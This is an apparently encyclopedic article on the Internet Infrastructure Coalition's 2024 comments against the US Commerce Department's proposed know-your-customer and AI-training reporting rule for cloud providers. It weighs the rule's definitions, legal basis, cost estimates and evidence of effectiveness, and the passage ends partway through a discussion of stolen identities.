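# The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's opposition to the 2024 US know-your-customer rule for cloud providers

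## What the proposed rule would have required, 2021 to January 2024

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of their foreign customers and tell the government when a foreign customer trains certain large AI models. The proposal was similar to the "know your customer" (KYC) rules in banking, which require a bank to establish who a client is before or while serving them. On April 29, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a trade group of hosting companies, data centers, cloud providers and domain businesses, filed about 40 pages of comments asking the Department to withdraw the proposal.

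The proposal concerned infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of processing, storage or networking on which customers can run their own choice of software. A virtual private server is the simplest case. A hosting company splits one physical machine into several virtual ones and rents them out separately. The company maintains the hardware and mostly leaves the software to the customer, who picks an operating system and might use it to run a web shop or a database.

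The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), described foreign hackers who rent American servers to steal data, spy or target critical infrastructure, then move quickly to replacement servers. By the time investigators obtain records through legal process, the attacker has often left and destroyed the evidence. Resellers, which buy IaaS products to offer them in whole or in part to someone else, can make attackers harder to identify. A foreign reseller may not record who its customers are, so an investigator who serves a demand on the American provider may learn the reseller's name but nothing about the attacker.

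### Two executive orders and a three-year wait

President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021) on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. Trump relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate certain foreign dealings during a declared emergency. President Obama had declared the emergency in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Robert O'Brien (2021), Trump's national security advisor, said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

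The 180-day deadline passed in July 2021 without a proposed rule. On September 24, the U.S. Department of Commerce instead published an advance notice, a document in which an agency asks the public questions before drafting a rule. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), the Department asked what providers already knew about their customers, what new checks would cost them and how European privacy law might interfere. It also asked whether providers could check foreigners without checking Americans, or whether the checks would "in practice necessitate the application of that requirement across all customers". The i2Coalition later based much of its case on that problem.

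The Department received 21 comments. According to its summary, many commenters supported record-keeping across a broad range of products, and commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers. Some thought any such rule would fail because capable attackers would evade identity checks. Most worried about cost. Commenters also reported that providers did not collect a uniform set of customer data, though they normally collected an email address and a payment method. ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021) called the order's identity-verification section "particularly problematic". The i2Coalition does not appear to have taken part in this round. Its 2024 filing cites 2021 comments from Microsoft and from the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, but none of its own.

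On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on artificial intelligence that the Trump administration revoked on January 20, 2025. The order added two duties to the unfinished rule. Providers would have to make their foreign resellers verify customers too, and they would have to report when foreign persons used their machines to train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department combined these duties with the earlier requirements in a single proposal, published on January 29, 2024, with comments due by April 29.

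| Duty | Origin | Proposed section of 15 CFR part 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify foreign customers and keep records on them | Executive Order 13984, section 1 | § 7.302 |
| Identify the people who own or control a customer | The Department's reading of "person" in Executive Order 13984 | § 7.302 |
| Certify compliance every year | The Department, to carry out the identity checks | § 7.304 |
| Make foreign resellers verify their customers | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(d) | § 7.303 |
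| Refuse or restrict accounts when the Secretary orders it | Executive Order 13984, section 2 | § 7.307 |
| Report foreign customers' training of large AI models | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(c) | § 7.308 |

Trump's order does not mention beneficial owners or annual certificates (the second and third rows), so the Department had some room to drop or soften both requirements. This is relevant to judging the later complaints.

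### Identifying the customer

Each US provider would have had to write down and follow a Customer Identification Program (CIP) suited to its size, its products and their risks. US resellers would also have counted as providers, though one that only resold services could have adopted its supplier's CIP by agreement. The rule would not have covered foreign subsidiaries of US providers. It was less clear what counted as an "IaaS product", and the coalition disputed this at length.

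Under its CIP, a provider would first have had to determine which customers were US persons. The term covered citizens, permanent residents, entities organized under US law and anybody located in the United States. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule would not have applied to the account. The draft required providers to conduct "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person.

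From a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect:

- full legal name, or every name under which a business operates;
- street address, and the places from which the customer would use the product;
- means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
- email address and telephone number;
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

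The proposed regulation would have required providers to collect all of this before opening an account, including records of visits to the account, which could not exist yet. The Department was also inconsistent about which customers the list covered. In the explanatory preamble, it wrote that CIPs must include the minimum data collection for all prospective customers. In the regulation itself, it applied the list only to foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and let each provider decide what to ask everyone else to find out whether they were foreign. The second version would have required less, but providers would still have had to ask every new customer for some information.

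The 2021 comments changed the proposal on at least one point of substance. Trump's order had named the national identification number among the records to keep, but the Bureau of Industry and Security left it out of the proposed rule. The Bureau explained that public feedback had persuaded it that checking such numbers would be unduly burdensome and was not needed to verify identity.

After collecting the data, the provider had to verify it well enough to form "a reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It could use documents, non-documentary methods, or both. Each CIP had to name the documents and methods the provider would accept, since the Department did not list any. It also had to cover when to refuse or close an account if verification failed, and how a legitimate customer could seek redress. The provider was supposed to verify the customer before opening the account, but the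 draft let a CIP set terms for using an account during verification, such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring.

If a customer was a company, the provider would also have had to check its beneficial owners, defined as individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or who own or control at least 25 percent of it. For example, if a Delaware software company had an investor in Paris with a 30 percent stake, the company would be a US person but the investor would be a foreign beneficial owner. The provider would have had to collect and verify the investor's details before renting the company a server. Customers would also have had to tell the provider whenever they added a beneficial owner.

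The provider would have had to keep all these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The Department explained that police might request them after an account came under suspicion. The provider would also have had to limit access within the company to people who needed the records, and protect the records with encryption or other means.

### Reporting to the Department

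Providers would have had to report on their CIPs as well as run them. In its first certification, a provider would have described its verification methods and its tools for detecting malicious activity, stated its number of customers, and listed all its foreign resellers. It would also have reported how many foreign accounts were still unverified and the date on which it would close each one if it remained unverified. Every year after that, the provider would have certified that it had reviewed its CIP and updated it for new products and threats. It would also have had to give notice of any significant change in its business between certifications. A new provider would have had to file before opening its first account for a foreign customer.

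The proposed rule would have let the Commerce Department order fixes to a provider's Customer Identification Program (CIP), request an audit, and require the provider to submit a copy of the CIP within ten calendar days. A provider with an approved Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP) would have been exempt from the CIP requirements but would still have had to report AI training.

The Department expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule and to give providers up to a year to bring their foreign resellers into compliance. It estimated the annualized cost to industry at between about $271,000 and $171.7 million.

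### Foreign resellers

The US government cannot easily regulate a hosting reseller in another country, so the proposed rule put the obligations on the American supplier. Each provider would have had to ensure that its foreign resellers maintained CIPs of essentially the same standard, collect the information for their certifications and file it every year.

The proposed rule's preamble and regulatory text differed on how quickly a provider had to act when a reseller fell short. Under the preamble, a provider with evidence that a reseller had failed to maintain a CIP had to end the relationship within 30 calendar days. Under the regulatory text, a provider that received such evidence had to "take steps to close" the reseller's account, and the 30-day deadline applied once the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing the relationship would increase the risk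 of malicious use. A reseller that fixed its program promptly might therefore have kept its supplier. This difference would have mattered to a small provider that made most of its foreign sales through one reseller.

### Special measures

The rule would also have let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or put conditions on foreign persons' US IaaS accounts. The Secretary could act against a particular foreign person with a pattern of obtaining US IaaS products for malicious activity, or of offering products that others used that way. The Secretary could also act against foreign persons throughout a jurisdiction if a significant number of people there were doing either. Before acting, the Secretary would have had to consult the heads of six other departments and agencies, including State, Defense and the intelligence community, and weigh the harm to US providers and to legitimate business.

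A measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. Providers would have had at least 180 days from the Secretary's determination to comply. That is slow for a rule premised on attackers abandoning servers quickly. Because the power would have done little to interrupt an attack in progress, it seems to have been meant for persistent offenders and lax jurisdictions.

### Reports on AI training

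The AI duty would have applied to any "covered transaction", meaning a dealing by or for a foreign person that leads, or could lead, to someone training a large AI model that might be useful in cyberattacks. The Department left the technical threshold for such a model to later notices, which the coalition also objected to.

Providers had to report covered transactions of which they had "knowledge", a term that included awareness of a high probability and extended to deliberately avoiding the facts. The report was due within 15 calendar days. A foreign reseller had the same 15 days to report to its American supplier, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Besides the customer's identity and payment details, each report would have given:

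- the estimated number of computing operations in the training run;
- its expected start and completion dates;
- the type of AI chip used;
- how the customer protects the trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs;
- any security incident in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code.

The Department's worked examples covered more than ordinary rentals. In one, a US company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a covered model. The investment counts as a covered transaction. In another, a US company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and midway through it becomes apparent that the model will meet the threshold. The deal becomes a covered transaction at that point, so checking only at signing would not have been enough.

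### Penalties

Trump's order did not specify penalties, so the Department proposed using those in IEEPA. Failing to maintain a CIP, missing a certification, continuing to deal with a non-compliant foreign reseller and making a false statement to the Department would all have been violations. The maximum civil penalty would have been $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A violation involving a $10 million training contract could therefore have brought a $20 million penalty, while the $250,000 figure would have applied to a cheap virtual server. Willful violations would have been crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Department wrote that unintentional violations were more likely to bring civil penalties than criminal ones.

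### The i2Coalition and its stake

The i2Coalition has more than 100 member brands, including web hosts, data centers, cloud and managed-service providers, and the registries and registrars that run and sell domain names. Most members are small or medium-sized businesses, though they operate globally. The Department judged that four large providers dominated the IaaS market, but it rejected an exemption for small firms, reasoning that attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network. A regional web host would therefore have had to comply without the millions of accounts over which a large provider can spread the cost of a compliance department.

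The coalition was therefore speaking for companies that expected the rule to cost them money. When it announced its filing, it predicted "costly, counterproductive, and disruptive impacts on the business operations of our membership". *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) warns that customers would leave for foreign competitors that ask fewer questions. It also describes customer lists as a closely guarded asset that resellers would not want to share with their suppliers. Domain businesses had a further concern, because in 2021 many commenters had urged the Department to help law enforcement obtain registry and registrar data, which had become harder to get since the European Union's privacy regulation took effect. The Department wrote in 2024 that domain name registration was not an IaaS product, but that the related service of domain name resolution was.

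Christian Dawson and Ann Morton submitted the comments for the coalition, with Henry Shi of the law firm HWG as counsel. They asked the Department to withdraw the proposal and work with industry on best practices against abuse. Failing that, they wanted a narrower definition of IaaS and safe harbors, which are specific practices the Department would agree in advance to treat as compliant.

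## April 2024: objections to the rule's breadth and its AI reporting duty

The coalition began with the definition of "IaaS product", because the proposed rule would apply only to companies that sold one. The Bureau of Industry and Security had copied the definition from Trump's 2021 order. It covered products that provided "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and on which the customer was "able to deploy and run software that is not predefined". It included free trials, and also managed products, in which the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance.

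The Department did not define "predefined", but presumably meant software that the provider has chosen in advance. A virtual private server clearly lets customers run other software, while a webmail account does not. Many services fall between these two, such as a web host that manages the operating system but lets customers upload their own scripts. The i2Coalition thought the word "software" made the problem worse, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology defines it to include data associated with a program. Under that definition, a customer who uploads a file could arguably be deploying software.

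### A VPN, a blog host and a content delivery network

In the preamble, the Department described a broader category than in the regulation, because it left out the condition about software. It wrote that the definition included every service in which the customer "does not manage or control the underlying hardware" and contracts with a third party for access to it. Its examples included content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website's files on servers near its visitors; proxy services, which relay a customer's traffic so that it appears to come from somewhere else; and domain name resolution, which translates a domain name into a server's numerical address.

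Customers of these services usually cannot install programs on them, so the coalition was right that the examples contradict the regulation's wording. Courts normally give a regulation's text more weight than its preamble, but few hosting companies would want to rely on that in a penalty case against the agency that wrote both.

The coalition proposed its own narrower definition in case the Department went ahead. The table applies all three versions to some common services.

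| Service | Regulation's text | Preamble | Coalition's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual private server | IaaS | IaaS | IaaS |
| Virtual private network (VPN) | Probably not IaaS | IaaS if a VPN is a "proxy service" | Not IaaS |
| Blog host with preset tools | Probably not IaaS | Unclear | Not IaaS |
| Content delivery network that only stores copies | Probably not IaaS | IaaS | Not IaaS |

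A VPN encrypts a customer's traffic and sends it through the provider's server. The i2Coalition argued that this involved no customer software, since the customer picks little more than a server location. The preamble did not mention VPNs, but they do much the same job as a proxy. The coalition worried especially about people under repressive governments who use VPNs for privacy. Most of them would be foreign persons, and a provider might have had to turn away those it could not identify. The Department had a security reason to include these services, since the coalition itself wrote in its filing that attackers can use "prevalent IP obfuscation services" to mask their location, but it needed a definition that covered them.

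The coalition feared that anyone starting a blog would have to pass an identity check. The regulation's text probably did not require one if the host supplied the publishing software and customers only wrote posts and chose among the host's designs and other tools. The text is harder to apply to a host that lets customers install plugins they have written themselves, because those are plainly software and the host did not choose them.

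Customers of a content delivery network decide which files it copies, but the coalition argued that they cannot "in any meaningful way" run programs on it. If storing and sending a customer's code counted, it added, so would email, messaging and cloud storage. This is a good argument for networks that only store copies, but some offer more. Cloudflare's Workers product, for example, runs customers' own programs on Cloudflare's servers. It seems to meet both conditions in the rule's text, so excluding all content delivery networks would have been about as inaccurate as including them all.

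The coalition's definition limited "software" to applications that can execute code capable of harming other systems and networks. It also required the customer to have "complete control over the contents and capabilities of the software", and specified that choosing from a menu of templates, scripts or modules was not enough. This would have made it clear that the rule did not cover blog hosts whose customers only choose from such menus. The "complete control" requirement is more doubtful, because a customer on a managed server can write dangerous programs without controlling everything else installed there. The limit to harmful code also fits badly with the AI reporting duty, since training a model does not in itself damage another system. A service that trained AI models from the provider's own templates might have been exempt from both the identity checks and the reporting.

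The Department's treatment of domain names had a similar gap. It excluded registration because a registrar gives the customer no computing resource, but it did not explain how a customer could run software on a resolution service. The coalition objected that the two services work together to help people navigate the internet, and made the modest request that the Department confirm a registrar would not become an IaaS provider by resolving the names it sells.

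### The Motion Picture Association's reading

The coalition cited earlier comments by the Motion Picture Association, the trade group of the major Hollywood studios, as evidence that others would stretch the definition. TorrentFreak's *MPA Wants Cryptocurrency Exchanges To Help Identify Online Pirates* reported that the association wanted the rule to cover web hosts, content delivery networks, domain name servers, registrars, payment processors, advertising networks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The association also wanted providers to check all their customers, including Americans, and to close the accounts of those who gave false details and did not correct them. It hoped the rule would help identify the operators of pirate sites.

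The i2Coalition presented this as one commenter's application of the existing definition. But according to TorrentFreak, the association worried that the definition was too narrow, so it was at least partly asking for new wording. The association's goal also differed from the Department's. The proposed rule defined malicious cyber-enabled activities as activities intended to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or information, which does not obviously cover streaming a pirated film.

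The Department adopted only part of the association's list. It included content delivery networks, proxies and domain name resolution, but excluded domain registration and did not mention payment processors or advertising networks. The coalition therefore had some reason to worry that the list of covered services might grow, though the worst examples in its filing came from Hollywood, not the Department.

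### Why checking foreigners meant checking Americans

A provider cannot see a customer's nationality when they sign up online, and an attacker abroad can claim to be American. The i2Coalition concluded that a provider would have to verify every customer to find out which ones are foreign. The Department had known about this problem since at least 2021, when it asked about it.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that providers "would not be required to verify the identity" of US account holders unless a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or someone resold it to a foreigner. But the regulation's text would have required some form of verification before exempting a US customer. Section 7.302(d)(1) required "reasonable due diligence" on customers who said they were US persons, in order "to ascertain the true identity" of the customer. Another paragraph exempted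 an account only if the provider "verifies" that the customer and all beneficial owners are US persons, using the same methods as for foreign customers.

The coalition exaggerated when it wrote that providers would have to verify everyone "in order to be certain" that they were not breaking the rule. The Department asked only for reasonable diligence and a reasonable belief, and it did not require documents. For a cheap server, a provider might have compared the billing address with the location of the customer's connection. An attacker with an American proxy and a stolen American credit card would pass that test, and the provider would then have to persuade the Department that it had been diligent enough. The Department gave no example of what would suffice, even for a product with very little computing power. The coalition expected cautious companies to respond by demanding documents from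 everybody.

Business customers would have been even harder to check, because providers would also have had to look for foreign beneficial owners. Companies often keep their ownership private, and the coalition saw no assurance that providers could rely on what customers told them about it.

The coalition also predicted that providers would have to "collect and retain information from every customer". It was right about collection, but the retention claim is less clear, because the draft's minimum records concerned foreign customers and beneficial owners, and verified US accounts were exempt from the remaining rules. But the draft also called for procedures to keep "all information obtained" during identification, which could include an American's answers. The Department asked commenters whether it should require secure deletion of data from accounts that only US persons could use.

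### Which AI models counted

To be covered by the Department's definition, an AI model had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". It also had to have capabilities that could aid or automate part of a cyberattack, such as finding software vulnerabilities or running a denial-of-service attack. Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), learns from broad data, works in many contexts and could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security.

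The i2Coalition argued that providers could not tell which models to report until the Department published its technical conditions. It said a criminal could use almost any AI model, even one that generated phone numbers to dial, so a provider would have to report every foreign customer that used AI. But the coalition quoted only the condition about capabilities, not the one about size, and a program that generates phone numbers does not need tens of billions of parameters. The coalition had a stronger case against the phrase "technical parameters of concern", which the Department left undefined and could have used to cover smaller models. Under the draft, a model that met the published conditions would count, but other models were not guaranteed an exemption.

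The coalition did not mention that Biden's order already contained a temporary threshold. According to section 4.2(c)(iii), as printed in the Federal Register (2023), a model counted until the Secretary decided otherwise if:

- training it required more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations;
- the training took place on a cluster of machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second.

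At full speed, a cluster of that capacity would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold. It would need roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision. Hardly any small or medium-sized hosting company could have offered such a cluster in 2024, so under this test the AI duty would have affected few of the coalition's members.

The threshold only partly rebuts the claim that no standard existed. It appeared in the president's order, not in the proposed regulation, which referred to future notices. The Secretary could have replaced it with a lower number at any time. A customer could also avoid it by using a smaller cluster for longer or splitting the work across two data centers. The order's separate reporting duty for AI developers applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever cluster was used.

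### What a provider could know

The i2Coalition argued that even with a clear threshold, a provider could not tell who had crossed it. It said its members had no means of monitoring what customers ran on their servers, and probably no staff who could evaluate an AI model. The Department seemed to assume otherwise, since providers' certifications had to describe the tools they used "to detect a training run" of a covered model.

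A provider knows from its billing records how many chips a customer rents and for how long. For instance, 1,000 H100 chips running for 30 days can perform at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations at 8-bit precision, a twentieth of the temporary threshold. A provider could rule out nearly all its customers this way without looking at their software. But the coalition's point about visibility holds for the few very large customers left, because billing records would not show whether they were training a new model, running a finished one or simulating the weather.

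The duty to report depended on "knowledge". The Bureau of Industry and Security defined this much as it does in its export controls, to include awareness of a high probability. The coalition called this "constructive knowledge", a legal term for what a person should have found out. The term overstates the definition, since a provider with no sign of a training run would not have been aware of a high probability of one. But the Department also wrote in the preamble that a provider would violate the rule if it "knows or should know" of a transaction and failed to report it, which supports the coalition's reading.

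The definition of a covered transaction added to the uncertainty because it included deals that "could result" in the training of a covered model. A provider that rented 100,000 chips to a foreign AI company might have had to report the deal even if the customer never explained what the chips were for. The 15-day reporting period began with either the transaction or the provider's knowledge of it, and the Department did not specify which date applied if a provider found out late.

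The coalition proposed letting customers certify whether their models met the technical conditions, and letting providers rely on the answer. This would have cost little, and many legitimate companies would probably have answered truthfully. The report also required details that often only the customer would know, such as how it protected the finished model. But a customer planning to build a tool for cyberattacks would have good reason to lie. The coalition itself warned that determined criminals would use stolen identities to get around the customer checks, and people willing to do that would be unlikely to hesitate to certify falsely.

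The coalition's proposal would have been stronger if it had barred providers from relying on an AI certification they had reason to believe was false. The coalition suggested a similar limit for some identity checks, where providers should be able to trust a foreign individual's statement unless they had specific reasons to believe it was false. It also cited a US broadcasting regulation that lets television distributors rely on programmers' certifications unless they know, or should know, that these are false. With such a limit, and a comparison between the customer's answer and the number of chips on the bill, self-certification would have been a reasonable way to handle most cases.

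### The legal objections

The i2Coalition called its legal review a "cursory scan", but each of its main arguments relates to a problem in the draft. It argued that the definition of an IaaS product was too vague to be lawful under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how US agencies make rules and how courts review them. It cited *Hikvision v. FCC*, decided four weeks before the filing, in which a federal appeals court rejected the Federal Communications Commission's definition of "critical infrastructure" as too broad. The conflict between the draft's text and its preamble would have made this argument fairly strong, though the Department could have fixed the problem in a final rule.

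The coalition made two other arguments about IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the proposal. IEEPA gives the president power over transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. One argument was that the Department was exceeding this power by making providers check Americans who bought servers from American companies. The Department could have replied that it was regulating foreign accounts, and that some screening of Americans was unavoidable. Companies already screen American customers against sanctions lists issued under IEEPA, although sanctions law mostly forbids dealings with listed people and does not prescribe a particular identity check. The objection would have been more serious if "reasonable due diligence" meant collecting documents from every customer. It hardly applies to the AI reporting duty, because every transaction covered by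 that duty involved a foreign person.

IEEPA also bars the president from regulating the flow of "information or informational materials" across borders, directly or indirectly. The coalition argued that identity checks would regulate it indirectly by making it more expensive to provide proxies and domain name resolution to people abroad. There was some precedent for reading the exception this broadly. In *TikTok v. Trump* (2020), which the coalition cited on another point, a federal judge blocked Commerce Department restrictions on the video app partly because they probably regulated informational materials indirectly. But those restrictions would have effectively shut down the app in the United States, whereas customers who pass an identity check can still exchange information. The coalition's argument is most plausible for VPNs and blogs and weak for a company that rents out AI chips,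 so a narrower definition of IaaS would have removed much of the objection.

The coalition's best legal argument concerned the Department's plan to set the AI threshold by publishing the conditions, and any later changes to them, as "interpretive rules". Under the APA, an agency must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. It can skip this step for an interpretive rule, which explains what an existing law or regulation already means, but not for a rule that creates a new legal duty.

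In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the Secretary's determination "a binding interpretation" and referred to later changes as "binding updates". A change in the number could have decided whether a company had to file a report or face a penalty, yet the number could not be derived from the phrase "technical parameters of concern". The coalition cited a similar case, *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996). A regulation required strong enclosures for animals, and the department had decided without public comment that fences around dangerous animals must be at least eight feet high. An appeals court held that the department could not derive the eight-foot minimum from the regulation's general words by interpretation.

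The Department had reasons to want a quick procedure, since AI was changing fast and Biden had ordered the Secretary to revise the conditions as necessary. The Department also invited comments on the definition and the process for updating it, but commenters could not evaluate a threshold they had not seen. The coalition asked the Department to delay the AI part of the rule until it had chosen the technical conditions and taken comments on them. A simpler solution would have been to put the order's 10²⁶ threshold in the proposed regulation, so that companies could comment on a specific number.

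## April 2024: objections on cost, resellers and effectiveness

The Department published a cost estimate with its proposal. It multiplied the number of firms it expected the rule to affect by the hours their managers and lawyers would spend on it, at $118 and $157 an hour. The coalition thought most of these inputs were far too low.

| Item | The Department | The coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 25 to 1,837 | Over 17,000 in the Census category that includes hosting |
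| New accounts to check | 100 to 1,000 per firm a year | "many orders of magnitude" more |
| One check | $39, for 20 minutes' work | $500 to $4,500, based on banks |
| Setting up a CIP | $9,440, for 80 hours' work | Upwards of $1 million for a smaller company |
| Annual total for the industry | About $271,000 to $171.7 million | No figure |

### Firms and accounts

The Bureau of Industry and Security had no data on how many companies sell IaaS products. For its low estimate, it counted a core group of about 25 providers and assumed there were no American resellers. For its high estimate, it added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, though it conceded that most probably did not resell IaaS.

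The i2Coalition proposed a Census category covering computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. This describes the coalition's members much better, but it also includes data-processing firms that may not rent out servers, so the true number could have been well below 17,000. It was almost certainly above 25, since the coalition alone has more than 100 member brands, many of them hosting companies.

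The Department gave no source for its range of 100 to 1,000 new accounts per firm. In the low estimate, 20 firms would each check 100 accounts a year, a total of 2,000 for the core of the American cloud industry. That total is hard to believe, given that the Department itself said four large providers dominate the market. The high estimate is about 1.8 million checks a year.

The coalition replied that the internet has nearly 200 million live websites and that billions of people use VPNs. These are worldwide totals of existing sites and users, so they are little help in estimating how many foreigners open accounts with US providers each year, and neither side had a usable figure for that.

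### What one check would cost

The coalition took its bank figures from a 2022 survey by Fenergo, a company that sells KYC software. Banks reported that a single review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

Neither side worked through the case of a host that opens 10,000 accounts a year and has to check them all. The checks would cost $390,000 a year at $39 each, or $5 million at $500 each. If a customer rents a server for $5 a month, even the $39 check would use up nearly eight months of revenue.

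The bank figures are probably a poor guide to that customer. The coalition did not say what kind of clients the banks were reviewing, but reviews lasting at least a month suggest companies with complicated ownership, not individuals opening ordinary accounts. The staffing figures suggest the same. The coalition reported that 97 percent of the banks had 500 to 3,000 full-time employees working on KYC, and that most conducted 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even a bank with 500 employees and 4,000 reviews a month would complete only eight per employee.

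The proposed rule did not require such thorough checks on individuals, and it allowed providers to verify them without documents. The bank figures are more relevant to corporate customers, because the provider would also have had to verify their beneficial owners, and twenty minutes seems much too short for that. The coalition pointed out that a person can control a 25 percent stake through another company, and that even publicly traded companies disclose only their direct shareholders.

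### What the Department left out

An automated check of an individual customer might cost less than $39, because no manager would have to spend 20 minutes on it. But the provider would first have to build or buy the system. The Department's $9,440 estimate covered only a manager's time to assess the company's products and risks and work out procedures. The Department acknowledged that providers would need secure record-keeping, but included no cost for software, engineers or an identity-verification vendor.

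One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work, costing more than $1 million. The coalition did not name the member or break down the figure, so the estimate is weak evidence of the amount, though better evidence that the Department had missed a type of cost. If only a tenth of the 1,837 firms spent $1 million each, the one-off cost would total about $184 million, more than the Department's highest estimate for a whole year.

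Some of the Department's other assumptions inflated its high estimate. It assumed that every firm would develop its own CIP, although resellers could adopt their suppliers' CIPs. It also assumed three CIP updates a year, when the rule required a yearly review. As a result, it expected firms to spend slightly more on updating their programs ($72.8 million) than on checking customers ($71.5 million).

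The Department also seems to have miscalculated its own costs. It expected each of 500 notifications to take two employees ten hours each, at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but the Department gave the total as $409,200.

### Resellers and their customers

Resellers usually sign up customers and take their payments. The i2Coalition argued that the rule would undercut resellers' business by making them give this customer information to their suppliers.

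The draft required less sharing than that. It defined a customer as someone who contracts with the provider, so resellers would have verified their own customers and kept the records. US resellers would have reported directly to the Department. Foreign resellers would have had to give their suppliers some sensitive information, including their number of customers, a description of their customer base and details of unverified accounts, but the certification did not require a list of verified customers. Only the AI reports would regularly have given suppliers the names of foreign resellers' customers.

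The coalition was wrong to say that the proposal "does not define who counts as a 'reseller'". Section 7.301 defined a reseller as a person with a Reseller Account, and it also defined "Reseller Account". The coalition discussed the second definition but doubted that it limited the customer-identification duties.

The coalition also asked when a service built on rented servers stops being resale. It feared that a company that rents servers to run a website where people upload their résumés might count as a reseller, because an uploaded file could count as software. That seems unlikely, since the company is offering a document service and its users cannot run programs. A company that rents servers and lets developers run code on them through its own tools is a harder case. The Department could have helped by giving examples.

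The coalition proposed covering only products bought for resale with the supplier's express authorization. Suppliers would not have been responsible for resellers they did not know about. But this would have left a gap for attackers, because someone who rented servers and passed them on without permission would not have counted as a reseller.

On small companies, the coalition complained that each provider would have "no alternative" to creating its own CIP. But section 7.302(b) let companies that only resold services adopt a supplier's CIP. This would have saved them from designing a program, though they would still have had to check their customers. A small host with its own servers could not have used this option.

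### The evidence that checks would work

The coalition's main evidence that the rule would fail came from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives that advises the White House. In December 2022 the White House asked the committee to study foreign attackers' use of American infrastructure. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that the identity checks in Trump's order "would be unlikely to decrease" such abuse.

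The committee based this on briefings from companies, government agencies and other experts. Several briefers said that the most capable attackers, such as those backed by governments, were the most likely to get past the checks. They could use American phone numbers, street addresses and internet connections to pass as Americans. The committee added that rules aimed only at foreigners would give attackers more reason to do this.

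The briefers did not all agree. Some government officials thought standardized customer data would help them monitor threats, while another had no data on whether the requirement would be useful. NSTAC acknowledged it had seen no rigorous studies of the tradeoffs and could find no data for a comparison with banking. Its conclusion was an informed judgment, and the coalition overstated it by claiming NSTAC had found the "exact opposite" of what the rule assumed.

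Many of the people making that judgment worked for companies the rule would have affected. According to NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), Scott Charney of Microsoft chaired the September 26 meeting where members unanimously approved the report. Stephen Schmidt of Amazon and Hock Tan of Broadcom led the study. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the head of cybersecurity policy at Amazon's cloud business gave them significant support. Google, Oracle and Cloudflare employees also served on the subcommittee, alongside two officials from the US cybersecurity agency. These companies know a great deal about abuse of their servers, but they had a financial interest in avoiding the rule.

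At the meeting, Tan stated the finding more cautiously, saying that KYC requirements "alone" were unlikely to reduce abuse. The committee was also assessing an earlier version of the policy, and it finished four months before the Department published its proposal. The proposal dropped national identification numbers and added duties for foreign resellers. Some briefers had objected that the earlier plan did not clearly cover resellers.

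The finding is also limited because preventing attacks was only one purpose of the proposed rule. The first purpose listed in the regulation was to help law enforcement obtain records. An attacker who used a stolen card might still leave a payment trail and connection times that could help an investigation, even if they did not prevent the attack. However, private-sector briefers told NSTAC that this benefit was also unproven.

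The Department wrote that it "lacks the data necessary to determine precisely the monetary benefits" and that it could not calculate with certainty how many attacks targeted the IaaS industry. It argued that attacks were costly and becoming more frequent, but did not estimate what share of them the checks might prevent, or how many the checks would have to prevent to justify their cost.

The coalition overstated its case when it wrote that the Department lacked even a hypothesis for why IaaS was a particular risk. It argued that a criminal could do the same things with a used laptop and open Wi-Fi, but a laptop in another country does not give its user an American IP address. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* explains that attackers rent virtual private servers partly to make foreign traffic look domestic, and abandon them before anyone can investigate.

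### Stolen identities, lost customers and repressive governments

The coalition predicted that attackers would respond with stolen identities or hijacked accounts. This objection had the most support. The Institute for Security and Technology described "a robust criminal market" for stolen IaaS credentials, often for dormant accounts. An attacker who buys these credentials avoids the check at sign-up. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) made a similar prediction.

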